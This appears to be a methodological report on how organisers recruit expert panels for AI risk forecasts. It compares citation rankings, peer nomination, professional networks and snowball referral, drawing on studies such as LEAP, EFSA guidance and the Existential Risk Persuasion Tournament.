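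Splitting is common too. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) checked author profiles at 30 institutions and found that OpenAlex had split 32.8% of researchers across two or more profiles, even after ignoring profiles with a single publication. The figure for Dimensions, another database, was 18.7%. OpenAlex also showed signs of merging more often than Dimensions. These numbers may overstate the problem LEAP faced, because most works missing from researchers' main OpenAlex profiles were under identifiers created in November 2025 or later, when the panel was already running.

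If a database splits an economist's 500 citations between profiles of 260 and 240, neither profile passes a threshold of 300. Splitting or merging profiles can also distort career stages. If a senior researcher's recent papers end up in a new profile, that profile looks like a successful newcomer's and may rank high among early-career authors. If the database merges a young researcher's profile with an older namesake's, the young researcher appears to have started decades ago and drops out of the early-career group.

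Errors in publication dates distort age-adjusted citation scores. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) compared 463 papers and found that OpenAlex's publication year differed from that of Clarivate, a commercial provider, for 162 (35%). Other databases supported Clarivate's dates. A small error changes the score most for recent papers. If the database makes the three-year-old paper with 600 citations one year too young, its score rises from 200 to 300, while the same error raises the ten-year-old paper's score only from 200 to 222. Rankings of early-career researchers are the least reliable because they are based largely on recent papers.

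Checking the top 200 names in a ranking by hand is manageable, taking about 33 hours at ten minutes each. An organiser who applies a threshold to thousands of people can check everyone close to it, but may miss someone whose badly split profile puts them far below it.

### People with few citations

Even accurate citation counts are hard to compare across fields. The economists whom LEAP found through RePEc had a median of 2,441 citations, less than a fiftieth of the median on the computer science lists. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the fields, because the computer scientists came from the very top of a much larger field. But a smaller gap remains among people who joined the panel, where the median was 7,100 for computer scientists and 2,200 for economists. A common threshold of 5,000 would have kept more than half of the computer scientists and removed more than half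 of the economists, without showing that either group knew more about AI's effects.

Murphy and colleagues had citation data for only 59% of the industry panelists in LEAP, compared with 95% of the computer scientists and 96% of the economists. The industry panelists with data had a median of about 9,100 citations, more than the computer scientists. A citation threshold would probably have left LEAP with a prominent-looking industry group of people who publish and excluded many engineers who build the systems but write few papers.

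Citation counts probably also understate the expertise of people in government and security. Someone who investigates attacks on computer networks writes reports for clients, and an intelligence analyst's best work may be secret. On a panel about misuse of AI, these people could know more than a researcher with 10,000 citations for work on image recognition. A citation count measures how useful other researchers found someone's papers, which is weak evidence of what that person knows about a particular danger. Whether prominent researchers forecast more accurately is a separate question.

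### Strata, separate cut-offs and other routes

The simplest remedy is to divide the candidates into groups, or strata, and rank within each one. LEAP did this with a separate list for early- and mid-career authors. Its organisers later also stratified by institution, taking eight leading AI professors from each of the ten highest-ranked departments on CSRankings, a ranking of university computer science departments. This stops one or two departments from dominating, although all ten are elite. Organisers must decide how many places each stratum gets, and there is often no obvious answer. If they give 100 places to younger authors and 200 to the most-cited, they have chosen to make younger people a third of the list.

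Strata also don't guarantee a balanced panel, because high-status invitees may be much less likely to accept. Karger and colleagues created a separate group for well-known economists, including every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics. They aimed for 50 participants from this group, but the final sample had 2.

Separate cut-offs for each field account for differences in citation habits. An organiser could admit the top 5% of authors in each field instead of everyone with 5,000 citations. But this brings back the problem of database categories, because the top 5% depends on which authors the database assigns to the field. Using the same percentage for every field also treats the fields as equally relevant, though the top 5% of biosecurity researchers probably know much more about biological weapons than the top 5% of computer vision researchers.

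People who publish little can realistically qualify only through a route that doesn't depend on citations. LEAP selected its policy group by employment. Murphy and colleagues combined two published lists of think tanks working on AI policy, which gave them 62 organisations or programmes, and drew five research staff at random from each where they could. To reach more industry staff, they used the business database Crunchbase to find companies working on AI that had raised at least $500 million, then picked technical employees at random. They aimed for 550 people and found 370. Crunchbase had no contact details for staff at three of the ten best-funded companies, so even this route left out part of the industry.

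Employment is a crude test because an engineer at a well-funded company may work only on data storage and have no particular knowledge of AI's effects. Organisers can ask for relevant experience instead, as Saeri and colleagues did with their two-year rule, but then they have to decide what counts as relevant. Two people might well disagree about whether a job in network security qualifies someone to judge risks from AI, whereas they can check a citation count and get the same number.

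## Asking peers to nominate panelists

People who work in a field often know of capable colleagues who publish little. In peer nomination, organisers ask people in the field for names, then pool and screen the answers before inviting anyone. The nominators needn't be panelists, so organisers can ask a senior official who would never spend eight hours on a forecasting survey but may spend ten minutes recommending people by email.

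Nomination differs from referral, in which people already invited suggest others. Organisers who collect nominations see all the nominees before offering anyone a place. If the list contains nine machine-learning researchers and no biologist, they can look for biologists first.

### Listing skills before names

Organisers can't tell which skills they need until they know what they will ask. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) sets out 15 steps, based largely on a joint European and American study of nuclear accidents. In the first four, organisers define the problem and the questions, including some that test the experts' performance. They identify experts in step five and select them in step six. They may go through the first seven steps several times, so they can still rewrite a question that none of the available experts could answer.

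The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) recommends putting the required skills in a table called a profile matrix, with kinds of knowledge as rows and kinds of workplace as columns. In its example, inspectors have found a bacterium in imported food, and the organisers want to know how much it multiplies on the way to the consumer. The rows cover subjects such as transport conditions and food processing, divided by country and by whether the expert knows this exact food or only a comparable one. The columns are importers, producers, government inspectors and academic scientists. The table has 120 cells, but the organisers look for only six people because one person can cover many cells.

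EFSA also marks each skill as essential or desirable. Expressing uncertainty as a probability is only desirable, because organisers can teach it in a training session. Without this distinction, a profile can easily become so demanding that nobody fits it.

For a panel on AI-assisted biological attacks, the rows of the matrix might be practical virology, language model testing, and the behaviour of people who have tried to make biological weapons. The columns might be universities, government agencies, companies and nonprofits. An organiser who filled it in would soon see that much of the knowledge about attackers is in government, where few people appear in author lists or citation rankings.

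*The Delphi Method as a Research Tool* (Okoli and Pawlowski, 2004) uses a similar form called a nomination worksheet. Its example is a planned study of online commerce in sub-Saharan Africa. The research team first lists relevant disciplines, organisations and publications without naming anyone, because otherwise it would probably think of people it already knows and describe the required skills to match them. It adds names only after the headings are complete, starting with its own contacts and then working through journals, directories and organisations. Okoli and Pawlowski acknowledge that a team's contacts are biased towards its own network.

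### Collecting and screening the names

The organisers then write to people on the worksheet and ask them to name other experts. Okoli and Pawlowski advise against inviting anyone at this stage. The organisers tell their contacts that they are gathering biographical information on experts, and they record who named whom. They can also use this record to check whether one person has supplied a large share of the list, such as a third.

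Nominators should come from different institutions, since colleagues in one laboratory tend to know the same people. In EFSA's example, the organisers look for scientists by searching publications, beginning with people who have a broad view of the field. To find practitioners, they write to public authorities, trade associations and companies and ask each to name a suitable person. The organiser of an AI panel could likewise ask a national cyber-defence agency, an association of insurers and the security teams of several AI companies for names.

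The wording of the request matters too. In its model letter to scientists, EFSA describes the expertise it needs and asks particularly for people who understand aspects that the recipient doesn't. It asks for names even from recipients who can't take part. EFSA also suggests asking for "counter-experts", people whose views oppose those of the experts first approached. This seems especially useful on a subject as divided as AI risk, because someone who expects a catastrophe can often say which sceptic has the best arguments.

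EFSA calls asking peers for nominations "snowballing". The word usually means referral, but EFSA sends its letters before it invites anyone to the elicitation. It keeps asking until the pool is stable and has more names than the panel needs.

The next step is to screen the candidates. Okoli and Pawlowski collect facts about each one, such as publications and years of practice, and sort them into one list per profession. The research team members rank each list independently, then reconcile their rankings. EFSA sends candidates a questionnaire that asks, among other things, whether, and how soon, they find out how accurate their judgments at work were. It warns organisers not to rely on job title, confidence, media presence or an employer's reputation. Unfortunately, these also make people more likely to think of someone when asked to name an expert.

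EFSA suggests that nominators could rate the people they propose on a 15-item scale, the Generalized Expertise Measure. Some items, such as whether the person has the necessary training, are useful. Others cover whether the person is charismatic or outgoing, and EFSA advises caution with those because such people may dominate a discussion. EFSA also doubts that anyone can rate a colleague impartially. It says it might be best to destroy the ratings once the panel is complete, which protects the candidates but makes the selection harder to check.

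After screening, organisers compare the remaining names with the matrix. If a cell is empty, they can go back to the nominators and ask about that skill alone.

### Twelve nominators, five names each

Organisers can also rank candidates by how many nominators mentioned them. This is quicker than comparing qualifications, but it favours famous people. Suppose an organiser wants eight panelists for an elicitation on AI misuse, and needs expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity, biology and policy. Three nominators from each field name five people each, and the 60 mentions cover 23 people.

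| Person | Main skill | Mentions | Top eight by mentions | Two places per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Machine learning | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Machine learning | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| C | Machine learning | 6 | Yes | No |
| D | Policy | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| E | Machine learning | 5 | Yes | No |
| F | Cybersecurity | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| G | Policy | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| H | Machine learning | 3 | Yes | No |
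| I | Cybersecurity | 2 | No | Yes |
| J | Biology | 2 | No | Yes |
| K | Biology | 1 | No | Yes |
| 12 others, none of them biologists | Various | 1 each | No | No |

Ranking nominees by mentions produces a panel of five machine-learning researchers, two policy specialists, one security specialist and no biologist. Only a quarter of the nominators work in machine learning, but researchers in that field get half of the mentions because its leading figures are known outside it.

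Nominators can only name people they have heard of. Suppose all 12 nominators know of A and three quarters of them recommend A, who gets nine mentions. If only two know of J, then J can't get more than two mentions, even if both consider J the best person in the country. The number of mentions therefore depends on how widely people are known as well as how highly they are regarded. An organiser could separate the two by circulating the pooled list and asking nominators to mark everyone they know well enough to judge, as well as everyone they would recommend. If nine of the 12 nominators who can judge A recommend A, and both of those who can judge J recommend J, then J no longer looks worse than A, although two opinions are weak evidence.

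Reserving two places for each skill replaces C, E and H with I, J and K. The panel now covers all four skills, but it includes K, who was nominated once, and leaves out C, who was nominated six times. K's nominator may be a former supervisor, so organisers should screen candidates with only one nomination most carefully. They also have to decide how many places to reserve for each skill, which they can't determine from the nominations.

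It would have been better to ask for names by skill from the start. Each nominator could have given up to two names for each skill they felt able to judge. The biologists would then have had to name biologists, instead of giving most of their five nominations to well-known AI researchers.

### Peer ratings and accuracy

Peer nomination assumes that experts can recognise expertise in each other. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride et al., 2011) tested this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts, mostly life scientists, who ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. Participants briefly introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected that person to answer test questions on the workshop's subject. A person's status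 was their average rating from the others.

The participants then answered between five and ten factual questions whose answers the organisers knew, for instance from unpublished experiments. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They saw everyone's answers, in most cases discussed them, and answered again. Burgman and colleagues measured how far each best guess was from the truth, on a scale that kept one very inaccurate answer from dominating a person's score.

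The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The signs in the last two columns are reversed from the original paper, so a positive number means people with higher ratings were more accurate.

| Workshop | People compared for accuracy | Rating and years of experience | Rating and accuracy, first answers | Rating and accuracy, second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
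| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Peers gave higher ratings to people with more experience, and all six correlations were statistically significant. The link with other credentials was less consistent, with correlations ranging from −0.12 to 0.59 for the number of publications and from 0.02 to 0.56 for qualifications. Participants largely agreed about who the experts were, as people's ratings of themselves had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 with their peers' ratings.

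They were much worse at predicting who would be accurate. None of the 12 correlations with accuracy was significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. It may still be a weak guide, since nine of the 12 correlations are in the expected direction. Their average, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 for both sets of answers, which would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The workshops were too small to detect moderate effects. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and the one for the second answers in the risk analysis workshop fell just short. A score based on five questions also depends a lot on luck, which would hide part of any real relationship.

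Burgman and colleagues say that publication records and years of experience are also unreliable predictors of accuracy. This is plausible, but they report correlations with accuracy only for peer ratings, so the evidence about credentials is less direct.

They advise testing experts and letting them discuss their answers. After discussion, the group's average answer was generally about as good as the best-regarded member's answers, or better. So an organiser doesn't need to worry much if the most recommended person declines, as long as several other competent people accept.

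Few studies seem to have repeated this comparison. EFSA, citing Burgman and colleagues, warns that social rank is a poor guide to knowledge. It recommends using references to check a candidate's credibility in the field, but not to give some experts' answers more weight than others'. This guidance remains in use, as *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, 2024) reports on courses that taught its methods to EFSA's staff and experts.

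Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) instead study a method that tests experts directly, using questions from their own field whose true answers are known or become known later. Experts score well if their ranges contain the true answer about as often as their stated confidence implies and are narrow enough to be useful. Organisers can then give more weight to the experts who score better. The method is an alternative to relying on reputation, but it doesn't test whether reputation identifies good experts.

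The virologists in the wet-lab study by Parry and colleagues made forecasts that were far too high despite their obvious credentials, which is a further reason for doubt. But nobody had asked peers to rate those virologists, so this is evidence about professional standing in general rather than peer ratings.

Peers may be even worse at spotting good forecasters of AI risk. EFSA explains that people learn to make good probability judgments when they get regular, rapid and reliable feedback. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Life insurance underwriters may wait years to see whether a customer makes a claim, and one study that EFSA cites found their risk assessments about as biased as those of students with no training in underwriting. Forecasting an AI catastrophe is more like underwriting, except that there has been no catastrophe to check forecasts against. A nominator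 may well know that a colleague understands how criminals write malware, but can't have seen how well that colleague estimates the chance of extinction. It makes sense to ask nominators who has the relevant knowledge, and to assess forecasting skill with test questions that resolve within a few months.

### Nominations in recent AI studies

Few AI risk elicitations from 2025 and 2026 describe pooling nominations before inviting anyone. The closest examples don't appear to report how many people made nominations or how many names each gave, so readers can't reconstruct a tally like the one above.

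Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, drawn from a database of experts that included professional referrals and from colleagues nominated by participants. Of these, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The nominations were closer to referrals, since they came from people who were already taking part. Because the 20% combines both channels, we can't tell whether nominated people were more willing to join than the others. Many panelists are also listed as authors on the resulting paper, which may have encouraged them to take part.

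*Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to assess 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. It concerned research priorities, not the probability of harm, but its recruitment followed several of the steps above. The organisers divided the subject into areas, searched the literature for names, and then asked specialists about leading figures in niche or emerging areas. They don't say how many of the names came from these specialists. They invited 515 people, of whom 53 (about 10%) took part, producing 546 assessments, or about five per area on average. After a preliminary look at the answers, the organisers sensibly contacted 45 more experts for areas with too few responses.

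Other surveys don't mention a nomination step. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the researcher emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 10% responded. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Asking safety researchers at five or six institutions for names would have taken little effort and would probably have produced a wider mix.

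These response rates suggest how many nominations a panel needs. Okoli and Pawlowski expected a list of about 200 experts for four panels of 10 to 18 people. If 20% accept, 200 names yield 40 panelists, just enough for four panels of 10. At 10%, each panel would have only five people. Nominated experts may accept more often if they are told in the invitation that a respected colleague recommended them, but none of these AI studies measured this.

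In the example with 12 nominators, 23 names would yield about five panelists if 20% of invitees accepted, and the biology places would be the hardest to fill. With only two biologists on the list, the chance that at least one accepts is 36%. The organiser would need 11 biologists on the list to raise that chance above 90%, so one good name for each skill isn't enough.

### The choice of nominators

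Peer nomination is most useful for finding people who are missing from publication databases, such as security staff, intelligence analysts and engineers at companies that keep their research secret. It can also find researchers with unpublished results. EFSA gives the example of scientists who failed to replicate a finding and couldn't get that published. If an organiser recruits only the researchers who published the original finding, the panel may be too confident in it.

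The main weakness is that the organisers choose the nominators. If all 12 nominators in the example had worked at AI companies, J and K would probably have received no mentions, leaving no candidates to fill a quota for biologists. The problem is worse when nominators tend to name people like themselves. Two teams could follow the same procedure and recruit very different panels because they began with different contacts. An outsider can check an author list against the conference proceedings, but can check a nomination list only if the organisers publish who the nominators were, or at least where they worked.

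Organisers can reduce the problem by having people outside the team choose some of the nominators, and by counting several mentions from one institution as one. EFSA advises using peer nomination only alongside databases, institutional contacts and internet searches, because it usually stays within one network. For an AI panel, organisers could take most machine-learning researchers from an author list and use nominations mainly to find people with skills the list doesn't cover.

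## Using professional networks and referrals

Peer nomination takes time because organisers collect and screen names before inviting anyone. Organisers who need a panel sooner often recruit through people they already know. They may send network invitations, either by writing to their own contacts or by asking a funder, research institute or mailing list owner to pass the invitation on. Or they may use snowball referral, in which the first people invited, called seeds, suggest others. Those people can then suggest more, over as many waves as the organisers allow.

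Professional networks and referrals suit small panels on specialised subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of language models and biological risk, which the institute called the largest of its kind, had 46 experts. An organiser with good contacts may be able to fill a panel of that size in a few weeks. Contacts can also reach specialists who have no public profile and assure them that the project is serious. But the panel tends to resemble the people with whom recruitment began.

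To recruit some of LEAP's economists, Murphy and colleagues looked up events on the economics of AI held since 2022. They invited presenters and attendees whose names were public, provided these people passed the same test of citations or institution as other economists. This was a compromise, since the hosts of an event choose who attends but outsiders can check the names. OpenAI organised nearly a quarter of the listed events, so economists invited by an AI company had an extra chance of joining.

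### Evidence that introductions help

People probably accept more readily when someone they know introduces the project, but the evidence from AI elicitations is indirect. LEAP invited 67 superforecasters, mainly through Good Judgment Inc., a company that maintains a list of highly accurate forecasters, and 60 (90%) took part. Of the 4,013 names on LEAP's expert lists, only 280 (7%) did. An established relationship probably explains part of this difference, but superforecasters presumably also enjoy forecasting, while a busy professor may see it as a chore.

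The 2013 poll by Müller and Bostrom has a similar problem. People who had attended a conference that Müller organised were more likely to answer than the most-cited authors (49% compared with 29%), but they had also shown an interest in the subject by attending.

Murphy and colleagues invited 172 people whom LEAP's panelists had referred but don't say how many joined, so the acceptance rate can only be estimated roughly. Their breakdown of panelists by original source adds up to 280, but the panel had 339 experts. If the other 59 all came through referral, about a third of the referred people accepted. Some of the 59 may instead have come from *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI, which included twelve panelists. Subtracting all twelve would still leave a rate of 27%, almost four times that for the expert lists. This would be encouraging, but the organisers don't explain the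 difference between the totals, and it could have another cause.

Even a reliable figure wouldn't isolate the effect of the introduction, because panelists probably recommend colleagues they expect to be interested. An organiser could test that effect by splitting a list of candidates at random and having a mutual colleague introduce the project to half of them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

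In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters, including some caused by AI. To find the experts, the institute contacted organisations working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers), university departments, and research labs at universities and companies. It also advertised through blogs and Twitter.

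One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The advertisement asked for people who had studied existential risk, "formally or informally", and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they qualified. Participants had to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and would earn between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. This kind of recruitment can be fast, as applications closed on 13 May and the tournament began in June.

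The advertisement also asked readers to share it and quoted people they were likely to trust, including Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of work on AI risk. Muehlhauser said he hoped the endorsement would help experts decide whether to contribute. Such endorsements act as an introduction for readers of that forum, but they would do little to persuade a machine-learning professor who had never heard of either man.

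Hundreds of people expressed interest, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. Two analysts independently reviewed publication records and work histories, and a third person settled disagreements. They chose 32 experts on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. The selection was much stricter than the advertisement, but the organisers could only choose among people who had come forward.

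The organisers acknowledged that they had drawn heavily on the effective altruism community. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The meetup figure is more informative, because someone can be an expert on AI, viruses or nuclear weapons without attending an effective altruism meetup, whereas specialists in existential risk would be expected to spend at least five weeks a year working on it.

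These ties make the results harder to interpret. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports that the AI experts' median probability of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 12%, compared with 2.13% for the superforecasters. The experts might have given the higher number because they knew more about AI, or because people already worried about it were more likely to see the advertisement and apply. The application form asked about people's views on existential risk. Organisers who use a form like this can check whether the applicants they accept are more worried than those they reject, but they can't check the views of people who never applied.

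Recruiting this way doesn't seem to have produced poor forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. On questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so less. On four AI measures, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% among superforecasters. But accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk, so the experts' better record on AI progress is little reason to prefer their 12% risk estimate.

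### Referrals from a funder

The Forecasting Research Institute relied on referrals more directly in a follow-up project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* says it recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the wider effective altruism community referred the concerned group, who were all experts in relevant fields. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields.

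The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and revising their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The concerned group's median probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Referral suited this purpose because the organisers needed people who were very worried about AI and could defend that view at length, and a foundation that funds work on AI risk knows many such people. But the 20% doesn't represent the opinion of AI experts in general, because the organisers picked those experts for being worried.

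Recruiting the two groups from different places also made their disagreement harder to explain. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. This could be a difference between worried and unworried people, or between specialists and generalist forecasters. The organisers could have better separated these explanations by asking AI researchers to refer colleagues who consider the danger small.

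For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would take such a change as a sign of new information. That is reasonable, but it means eleven people who follow the same colleagues' opinions provide less independent evidence than eleven who don't.

For the 2025 study of biological risk, the institute drew on a wider range of places, including workshops on AI and biosecurity. Recruiting through workshops relies partly on networks, since the hosts of small ones usually invite people they know. The institute describes where the experts worked or met, but not who approached them. Readers also can't tell from a job at a biosecurity think tank whether someone belongs to the effective altruism community. Questions about meetups and hours worked, like those the institute asked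 in 2022, give them at least a rough idea.

### LEAP's referral round

LEAP's organisers recruited their panel mainly from lists and used referrals to add to it. Murphy and colleagues asked each respondent to name two people they expected to largely agree with and two they expected to largely disagree with, and left room for further suggestions. They invited 172 more people as a result.

Asking people to name opponents is an easy way to counter their habit of recommending friends. Someone who doubts that AI will change the economy much has to think of a colleague who expects that it will. But people may name a famous opponent who is already on the list, or a close colleague with whom they disagree about one detail, and neither adds much variety. The organisers don't report how many of the 172 came from each half of the prompt, so readers can't tell how well it worked. They also don't report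 how many people made referrals. At four names each, as few as 43 people could have supplied all of them.

Referred people had to pass a filter, which they could do in any of three ways:

- by meeting the requirements of one of LEAP's other sources, such as those for staff at think tanks working on AI policy
- by having more than 1,000 academic citations
- by having more than 300 citations, if they were a doctoral student or postgraduate researcher.

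The filter removed only 7 of the referred people who had enrolled. Those who remained had 11.6 years of experience on average, compared with 14 years for people on the initial lists, and 75% of each group had a postgraduate degree. So panelists seem to have recommended people with fairly similar qualifications but slightly less experience.

The filter was also easy to pass. A referred computer scientist needed 1,000 citations, while the median person on LEAP's citation lists had more than 137,000. Murphy and colleagues' wording of the rule doesn't require the citations to be for work on AI. The small number of exclusions is therefore only weak evidence that panelists made good referrals.

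The organisers kept referred people's answers in the results but left those people out when setting the targets for weighting. The targets describe the people on the initial lists. For example, 60% of the people on those lists lived in North America. If referral had brought in mostly North Americans, the target would have stayed at 60%, and each North American's answer would have counted for less. If the targets had included referred people, panelists' choices of whom to refer would have changed the population that the panel was supposed to represent.

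This protects the results only against differences in traits the organisers measured. If referred people were more excited about AI than listed people of the same age, profession and continent, their answers would still raise the forecasts. Organisers can check for this by calculating the results with and without referred people and publishing both.

### Very small panels

Knowing how panelists were recruited matters most when the panel is small. Calling the nine experts behind the 2025 cybersecurity risk model a convenience sample leaves out who approached them, how many others declined, and whether any of the nine worked together.

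Larger studies can be just as hard to interpret if they recruit experts through several routes, as Saeri and colleagues did for their 2026 Delphi study. If a study reports only the combined answers, readers can't tell whether referral changed the result.

Statistical checks don't replace this information. In their wet-lab study, Parry and colleagues redrew answers at random to estimate how far chance could have moved the result, but this method assumes that each person's answer was independent. If five of their 17 virologists had trained in the same laboratory, the real uncertainty would be larger than calculated.

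An organiser can test how much a panel depends on one contact by removing that contact's referrals and recalculating the result. Suppose nine experts put the probability of some attack at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 20%. The median is 5%. If one colleague had referred the four experts with the highest answers, the median without them would be 2%. The colleague may know the people who understand the threat best, so this wouldn't prove that the 5% is wrong. But readers should know that one person's referrals could more than double the estimate.

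### Seeds, referrals and waves

How fast a panel grows through referral depends on three numbers: how many names each participant gives, what share of those people are both new and eligible, and what share of those accept. Multiplying them gives a growth factor:

g = names per participant × share new and eligible × share who accept

If s seeds and the people they bring in each recruit an average of g new people, the first wave after the seeds has about s × g people, the next about s × g², and so on. When g is below 1, each wave is smaller than the last, and the panel can't grow much beyond s / (1 − g) people, including the seeds.

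The table starts from 20 seeds and assumes that half the names are new and eligible.

| Names per participant | Share who accept | Growth factor | Seeds | Second wave | Third wave | Fourth wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.25 | 20 | 25 | 31 | 39 |

If each panelist suggests four names, referrals add modestly to a panel. Even if a quarter of the people invited accept, 20 initial panelists lead to a panel of about 40 at most, and three quarters of the possible gain comes in the first two waves of referrals. If each wave takes three weeks, an organiser has little reason to continue after the second.

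Asking each person for ten names produces a long list quickly, but the share of new names falls as people start naming colleagues who are already on the panel. It also gives sociable people more influence. Suppose the first 20 people asked can each give as many names as they like. If most give two or three but one gives 30, that person could easily supply a third of the invitation list. A limit of four names would hold their share to around a tenth, or less if everyone else also gives four.

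Organisers therefore do better to start with more seeds than to ask each seed for more names. A panel that needs five kinds of expertise could start with 15 seeds, three for each kind, all with different employers. If one of the three biologists suggests nobody, the other two may still provide enough names. Drawing some of the seeds from an author list also helps, because otherwise every chain of referrals begins with someone the organisers or their partners know.

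More waves of referrals can reach people further from the organisers' own circle, but a panel of 20 or 30 fills up before the chains get very long. A second wave makes most sense when the first has left a gap. The organisers can then ask for people with the missing skill or, if the gap is in opinions, for people who disagree, as LEAP did.

### The same screen for everyone

Referred candidates should meet the same standard as people recruited from a list. Otherwise, a critic can fairly say that knowing someone made it easier to get in. But applying LEAP's citation rankings to referred computer scientists would have made referral almost useless, since nearly everyone who ranked high enough was already on the list. Referral can add qualified people only where the list is incomplete, or where the organisers drew a random sample from a longer list, as LEAP did with think-tank staff.

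The solution is to set eligibility criteria that don't depend on how organisers find people. An organiser might require two years of work on the security of AI systems or two publications on the subject, then apply that rule to everyone, whether they came through a conference, a ranking or a colleague. The organisers of the 2022 tournament similarly reviewed the publications and work history of everyone who expressed interest.

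Organisers should screen candidates before inviting them, because turning someone away after they have enrolled wastes their time and may embarrass whoever recommended them. The person doing the screening shouldn't know who made each referral, because it is hard to reject a candidate on the merits when an eminent panelist, such as a Nobel laureate, has suggested them.

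## How networks and referrals reproduce their first members

A common screen keeps unqualified people off a panel, but those who pass may still share the outlook of whoever suggested them. Sociologists call the underlying tendency homophily, which *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) defines as the principle that contact occurs at a higher rate between similar people than between dissimilar people. The review finds homophily in marriage, friendship and work, and also in weaker links such as knowing about someone, which is all a referral requires.

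People can be similar in status, such as age, education and occupation, or in values and beliefs. Both kinds of similarity affect an AI panel, since its first members may name people who share their profession or their level of worry about AI. McPherson and colleagues report that schools, workplaces and voluntary organisations supply most of people's ties outside the family. An organiser who asks for names will therefore tend to hear about co-workers, former classmates and members of the same societies.

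### The mix of people available

Some similarity arises just from who is around. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and they call any similarity beyond it inbreeding homophily. In one of their examples of inbreeding homophily, a sample of Jewish men in Detroit, 80% of the men's friendships were with other Jews. Random friendships would have produced very few of these, because Jews were a very small part of the population.

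Suppose a field has 80 machine-learning researchers and 20 biologists. If people suggest colleagues without regard to profession, about 80% of everyone's suggestions will be machine-learning researchers. Suggesting 80% from one's own profession therefore matches chance for a machine-learning researcher, but for a biologist it is four times what chance would produce. The biologists may suggest each other because they all work in the same building, not out of favouritism.

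If people name others in proportion to the mix of professions, seeds from any profession will eventually lead to biologists, and the organiser only has to reserve places for them. If machine-learning researchers hardly ever name biologists, the organiser needs to include biologists among the seeds.

### A model with two groups

A simple model shows how naming habits change a panel from wave to wave. Divide the field into groups A and B. Let a be the chance that a member of A names an A, b the chance that a member of B names an A, and x the share of A in the current wave. The share in the next wave is

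x′ = b + (a − b)x

Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, so both groups mostly name their own members. If 60% of the seeds are As, the share of As is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 52% in the next wave and 46% in the one after. The table continues this calculation and adds three other cases.

| Naming habits | Seeds | Second wave | Third wave | Fourth wave | Fifth wave | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, b = 0.1 | 60% | 52% | 46% | 42% | 40% | 33% |
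| a = 0.8, b = 0.1 | 10% | 17% | 22% | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

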